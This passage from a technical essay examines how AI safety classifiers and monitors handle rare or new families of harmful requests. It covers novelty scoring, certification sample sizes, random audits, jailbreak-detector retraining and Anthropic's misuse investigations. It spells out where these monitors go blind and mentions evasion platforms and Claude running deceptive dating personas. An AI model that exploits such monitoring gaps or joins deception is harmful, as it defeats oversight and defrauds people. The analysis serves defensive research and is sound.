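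Correcting for real prevalence has the same limit. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tests a method called EM, which estimates the current share of each label from unlabelled data and adjusts the probabilities to match. In a simulation, its estimates were much closer to the true shares than uncorrected estimates were, even when the original probabilities were poor. But the method only rescales probabilities, so a probability of zero stays at zero. It also assumes that each class still looks the same and only its share has changed, whereas a new family changes what harmful requests look like.

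The remedies can still help indirectly if the developer applies them to the whole "harmful" label. Lowering the bottom of the review band from 0.001 to 0.0004, as in the balanced example, would send a new kind of request scored at 0.0008 to review, but the shopping-agent request scored at 0.0002 would still pass.

### Rare known harms that look new

Novelty scoring does not require examples of the new family, but it easily mislabels rare known families as new. The density of familiar requests at any point is the sum of the known families' densities, each weighted by that family's share of the training data. A rare family therefore adds little density even where its own requests are concentrated.

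Suppose a request is typical of one known family, where such requests are 100 times as common as in outside data, and no other family contains anything similar. If the family makes up a tenth of the training data, the ratio of outside to familiar density is 0.1, which is low enough for a confident verdict in the earlier example of the combined rule. If the family makes up one in 10,000 training examples, the ratio is 100 and the system abstains, even though the request is just as typical of its family.

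Flagging rare but known families along with new ones lengthens the review queue. Suppose 1,000 requests a day come from rare but known families and 10 from a new one, and the detector flags 60% of each. Reviewers then see 600 known cases and 6 new ones each day. The known cases may deserve review for other reasons, but they do not need a new category.

Small samples make the confusion worse, because a classifier that has seen only a handful of examples of a class has seen them in only a few settings, so an ordinary new example can look strange. *EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) addresses this for images in two ways. It adds several abstention classes to the classifier and trains them on unlabelled outlier images, assigning each outlier to whichever abstention class currently scores highest. The total probability of those classes is the novelty score. The method also pastes parts of images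 from rare classes onto outlier images, so that the classifier learns to recognise the object and ignore the background.

Across their tests, Wei and colleagues' method raised AUROC for detecting outliers by an average of 2.0 percentage points over the best earlier method, and accuracy on the known classes by 2.9 points. They also found that a classifier that does well on known classes isn't necessarily good at detecting outliers, so a guard developer would have to test the two abilities separately.

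A text version could place the few known examples of a rare harm in many settings, such as emails, code comments and long conversations. The developer would also need a large collection of unusual requests to train the abstention classes. The classifier would learn to separate rare known harms from those requests, which may not resemble the next new harm.

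## Can few labels set the threshold and turn flags into a new category?

An operator needs few labelled examples of a harm family to show that a classifier catches nearly all of it, either by blocking each request or by abstaining on it. If the classifier misses a share m of the family, the chance that it catches all n randomly chosen examples is (1 − m)^n. When m is 5%, this chance drops below 5% at n = 59. An operator whose classifier catches all 59 of 59 examples can therefore say with 95% confidence that it misses at most 5% of the family.

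Finding the examples is the hard part. The table's last column shows roughly how many random requests reviewers must label to find them if one in a million requests belongs to the family.

| Largest share missed | Examples needed if the classifier catches all | If it misses one | Random requests to label, if it catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 5 million |
| 20% | 14 | 22 | 14 million |
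| 5% | 59 | 93 | 59 million |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 299 million |

At 30 seconds per request, 59 million labels would take one person about 250 years of full-time work. The figures also assume that reviewers would recognise the family when they saw it. The operator can't certify anything for a family nobody knows about, because there are no examples to test.

Easier ways to get examples don't solve the problem. In the review queue described earlier, six of a new family's ten daily requests reached reviewers, who would have 59 examples within ten days. But every request in the queue is one the classifier abstained on, so the classifier would pass the test with 59 out of 59 while missing 40% of the family. A developer could instead ask a language model to write the examples, but the certificate would then cover requests written by the model, which may differ from what users send.

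### What an overall guarantee still covers

Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee on selective risk needs only a random sample of all traffic, so it doesn't require many examples of any one family of harmful requests. But it limits only the average error rate, which can stay low even when the classifier gets a rare family wrong.

A sample of 10,000 labelled requests has a 99% chance of containing nothing from a family that makes up one request in a million. In that case, the algorithm sets the same threshold as it would if the family did not exist. Missing the whole family adds about one error per million decisions. If the target error rate is 1% and the rate on other traffic is 0.8%, the family would have to grow to about one request in 500 before the overall rate passed the target. On a service with 10 million requests a day, that is 20,000 a day.

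The guarantee is still useful for common harms and wrongful blocks, which make up most of the errors. If a new family of harmful requests is tiny, its size means that it barely weakens the guarantee, but also that the guarantee offers no protection against it.

### Thresholds on unfamiliar inputs

A larger change in traffic can make a threshold unusable, as it did in the abstention test by Pham and colleagues. They tuned the threshold on versions of only 100 safety cases. On unfamiliar formats, the guard trained without a calibration penalty would have given reviewers about three times the work they were staffed to handle.

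The penalty kept the workload much closer to the planned level, but the benefit of abstaining varied across test sets. On PolicyGuardBench, the guard handed over more than a fifth of the cases, yet its F1 was only 2.4 points higher on the cases it decided than on all cases. On the other two test sets, the gain was between 7 and 9 points.

Simple recalibration with temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant, would not have fixed the threshold. With two labels, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the confidence scores, so a threshold retuned on the same 100 cases would have sent the same requests to review. Pham and colleagues also tried this method on ATBench, where it reduced the calibration error from 26.4 points to 22.4, while the penalty reduced the error to 7.9.

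An operator who cares mainly about workload can reset the threshold without labels by reviewing the least certain 20% of each day's requests. The queue then stays the same length, but the operator can no longer use the abstention rate to detect a change in traffic and would have to watch how far the threshold moves instead. Controlling the error rate is harder because it requires labels from the new traffic.

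### The labelling loop and its blind spot

Most of those labels come from the review queue. The classifier abstains on some requests, reviewers label them, and the developer retrains with them added to the training data. Researchers call this active learning because the model's scores help determine which examples people label. In 2023, Markov and colleagues at OpenAI described a moderation classifier built this way. They used active learning because harmful text was rare in their traffic, and they labelled some random requests as well as those with high or uncertain scores.

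The random requests matter because a loop that relies on abstention alone collects labels only where the classifier is unsure. Suppose the classifier abstains on six of a new family's ten daily requests and confidently passes the other four. After a month, the developer has 180 labelled examples, all from requests the classifier was unsure about. Retraining on them will probably help with similar requests. It may also help with the kind the classifier passed, but the developer can't tell, because none of those 120 requests has a label. If the developer treats unreviewed requests as safe, those 120 enter the training data with the wrong label.

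A family that the classifier always passes with confidence never enters the loop at all.

### What a random audit can find

A small random sample of the requests that the classifier passed will rarely include a confident mistake from a new family, because it includes such mistakes only in proportion to how common they are. If reviewers label 1,000 of the roughly 10 million requests passed each day, they will find one of the four missed daily about once every 2,500 days, or seven years.

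An audit is more useful for estimating the maximum amount of missed harm. If reviewers find nothing harmful in n random requests, the operator can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below about 3/n. A month of audits covers 30,000 requests, so if reviewers find nothing harmful, the limit is about one in 10,000. On this service, there could still be up to 1,000 missed harmful requests a day.

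The operator can do better by auditing some requests more often than others, as long as every passed request has some chance of selection. Suppose 1% of passed traffic, or 100,000 requests a day, has a high novelty score, and this group includes two of the four missed requests. If reviewers spend half their 1,000 daily labels on the group, they read one in 200 of its requests and find a missed request about every 100 days. A novelty score can therefore help the operator choose what to audit even if it raises far too many false alarms to be used for blocking.

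To estimate the total number of harmful requests from such an audit, the operator must weight the results. Each harmful request found in the unusual group counts as 200, and each one found in the rest of the traffic counts as about 20,000. The estimate is right on average, but a single find in the rest of the traffic will change it greatly.

### Retraining as attacks change

Some changes are gradual enough for a classifier to follow without reviewers. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The miss rate of a detector trained only on the first month rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then tried retraining the detector every week, using either human labels or its own.

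| Training | Jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate | At a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, with human labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, with the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

The detector's own labels worked as well as human labels. Piet and colleagues attribute this to jailbreaks changing slowly, so that each week's were similar enough to earlier ones for the detector to label them correctly. Their data also made the task easier than finding a new harm family. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the team sampled by popularity and combined with different harmful requests. Jailbreaks made up a sixth of the data, so the detector received about 90 a week.

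Piet and colleagues expect this kind of retraining to fail on a completely new attack. The detector could label such an attack harmless, and the next round of training would then reinforce the mistake. For these cases they built a separate method, active monitoring, which tests what a prompt does to a model:

1. Keep only prompts whose replies OpenAI's moderation service flags as harmful.
2. Use a language model to separate the harmful request from the text around it.
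3. Combine the surrounding text with ten known harmful requests, each for a different kind of harm, and run them through a small model. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, classify the text as a jailbreak.

Active monitoring requires no labelled jailbreaks. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful replies, whereas the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. But active monitoring caught some computer-generated attacks that the retrained detector missed. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert analysts, because its false positives could spoil automatic retraining.

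The method finds new disguises for known harms. A plainly worded request for an unlisted harm has no disguise to extract, and it would pass the first step only if the moderation service already classified the reply as harmful.

### Learning from unlabelled traffic

Traffic that nobody has labelled can still help train a novelty detector. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, worked out conditions under which it does. Like the second estimator of Narasimhan and colleagues, their method, SAL, uses a live sample that mixes familiar and unfamiliar data. It looks for the unfamiliar part in four steps:

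1. Train a classifier on labelled, familiar data.
2. For each live example, take the classifier's predicted label and compute the gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that label better. Subtract the average gradient for familiar data.
3. Find the direction in which these differences are largest overall, and score each example by the square of its difference in that direction.
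4. Treat examples above a threshold as candidate outliers, and train a new classifier to tell them from familiar data. The threshold can be the score that 95% of familiar examples fall below.

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the method wrongly accepted 1.88% of unfamiliar images, compared with 7.80% for the most similar earlier method.

The theory requires plenty of data, a large model, and live traffic that differs enough from familiar data. In simplified form, the last condition is

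(1 − η)² ζ² > 8β₁R*,

for some η between 0 and 1. Here ζ measures how far the live mixture departs from familiar data, β₁ describes the smoothness of the loss, and R* is the lowest loss the model can achieve on familiar data.

This condition is very hard to meet when a family is rare. A family that makes up one request in a million changes the mixture by only about a millionth, so ζ will probably be tiny and R* would have to be almost zero. Rarity also makes filtering difficult. Among 10 million requests, a threshold that 5% of familiar requests exceed would flag about 500,000 ordinary requests and at most ten novel ones, so the new classifier would mostly learn to separate ordinary requests from one another.

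Unlabelled traffic should be more useful once another method has narrowed it down. The new family made up one in 8,300 requests in the review queue, compared with one in a million in all traffic, and its share could be much higher among a single suspicious account's requests.

### From scattered flags to a family

A new category begins when someone notices that several odd requests have the same aim. This is unlikely in the example queue, where 52 reviewers share six such requests a day and a reviewer who sees one could easily think it is an isolated case.

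Clustering groups similar requests together. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, a tool that tracks what people ask Claude, much as Google tracks search trends, and can also detect new threat actors. Anthropic says in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that it groups conversations into high-level topics to analyse traffic while protecting privacy.

High-level topics are probably too broad to reveal a rare family. Over a month, the example queue would hold 1.5 million requests, 180 of them from the new family. If software sorted the whole queue into 500 topics, the average topic would hold 3,000 requests, and the family would be at most a small part of one. If it made 15,000 groups of about 100 requests instead, the family could fill one or two groups by itself. Reviewers could read three requests from every group, or 45,000, in about the time they now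 spend on one day's queue. But this works only if the software groups the family's requests together. It might instead scatter requests from the shopping-agent scheme across several groups of ordinary product descriptions.

Summaries can reveal harm that is spread over many interactions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, introduced one such method as early research after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer. The system summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together for signs of a problem with the account. Anthropic says this helps it spot behaviour that may look like a violation only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations.

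Human investigators also search for patterns that these systems miss. They look for unusual spikes in account activity, compare outside reports with Anthropic's records, and monitor hacker forums and social media. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, their leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, and their findings help improve classifiers and policies. For example, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then updated its classifiers and extended its probes to cover high-risk behaviour that the analysis revealed.

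Once investigators can describe a family of harmful requests, a guard that reads a written policy can cover it without labelled examples. But showing that the guard catches at least 95% of the family still takes 59 randomly chosen examples.

### What Anthropic's investigators found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One new category was the development of conventional weapons, with six cases that include guidance software for rockets in Yemen and a Russian project to build an autonomous drone swarm. Anthropic has launched new classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. This is an example of investigations leading to better detection, but Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited weapons work, so the company had named the harm before it found these cases.

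In a biology case in May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the applicants planned to do the work at a military institute. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developers had also built a way to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. The block on a known harm was the first signal of an evasion network that the classifier could not have identified by itself.

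Two other investigations began with outside tips. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted Anthropic to an influence operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led to one in Kenya. For most of the other cases, Anthropic mentions only "internal investigations" or "internal detections", or does not say how it found the activity. Low confidence, a novelty score or Claude's self-assessment may have provided the first signal in some of these cases, but Anthropic does not attribute any of the discoveries to these methods. The cases are therefore weak evidence for or against abstention.

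Some of the misuse would have been hard to find from scores on individual requests. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked with at least 25,000 people during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange showed the deception or the charges. In the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude almost always stayed in character.

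In two other cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins. The biology classifier let most of this work through because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons, not to judge research on new compounds. Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts for breaking its regional restrictions.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states, a kind of audit that did not depend on a classifier's verdict. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful ends. Selecting traffic by institution makes the search much smaller than a random audit, but it misses people whose affiliation Anthropic can't trace. Anthropic chose to publish the most notable and novel cases it had identified, so readers can't use them to estimate what share of new misuse its investigators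 find.
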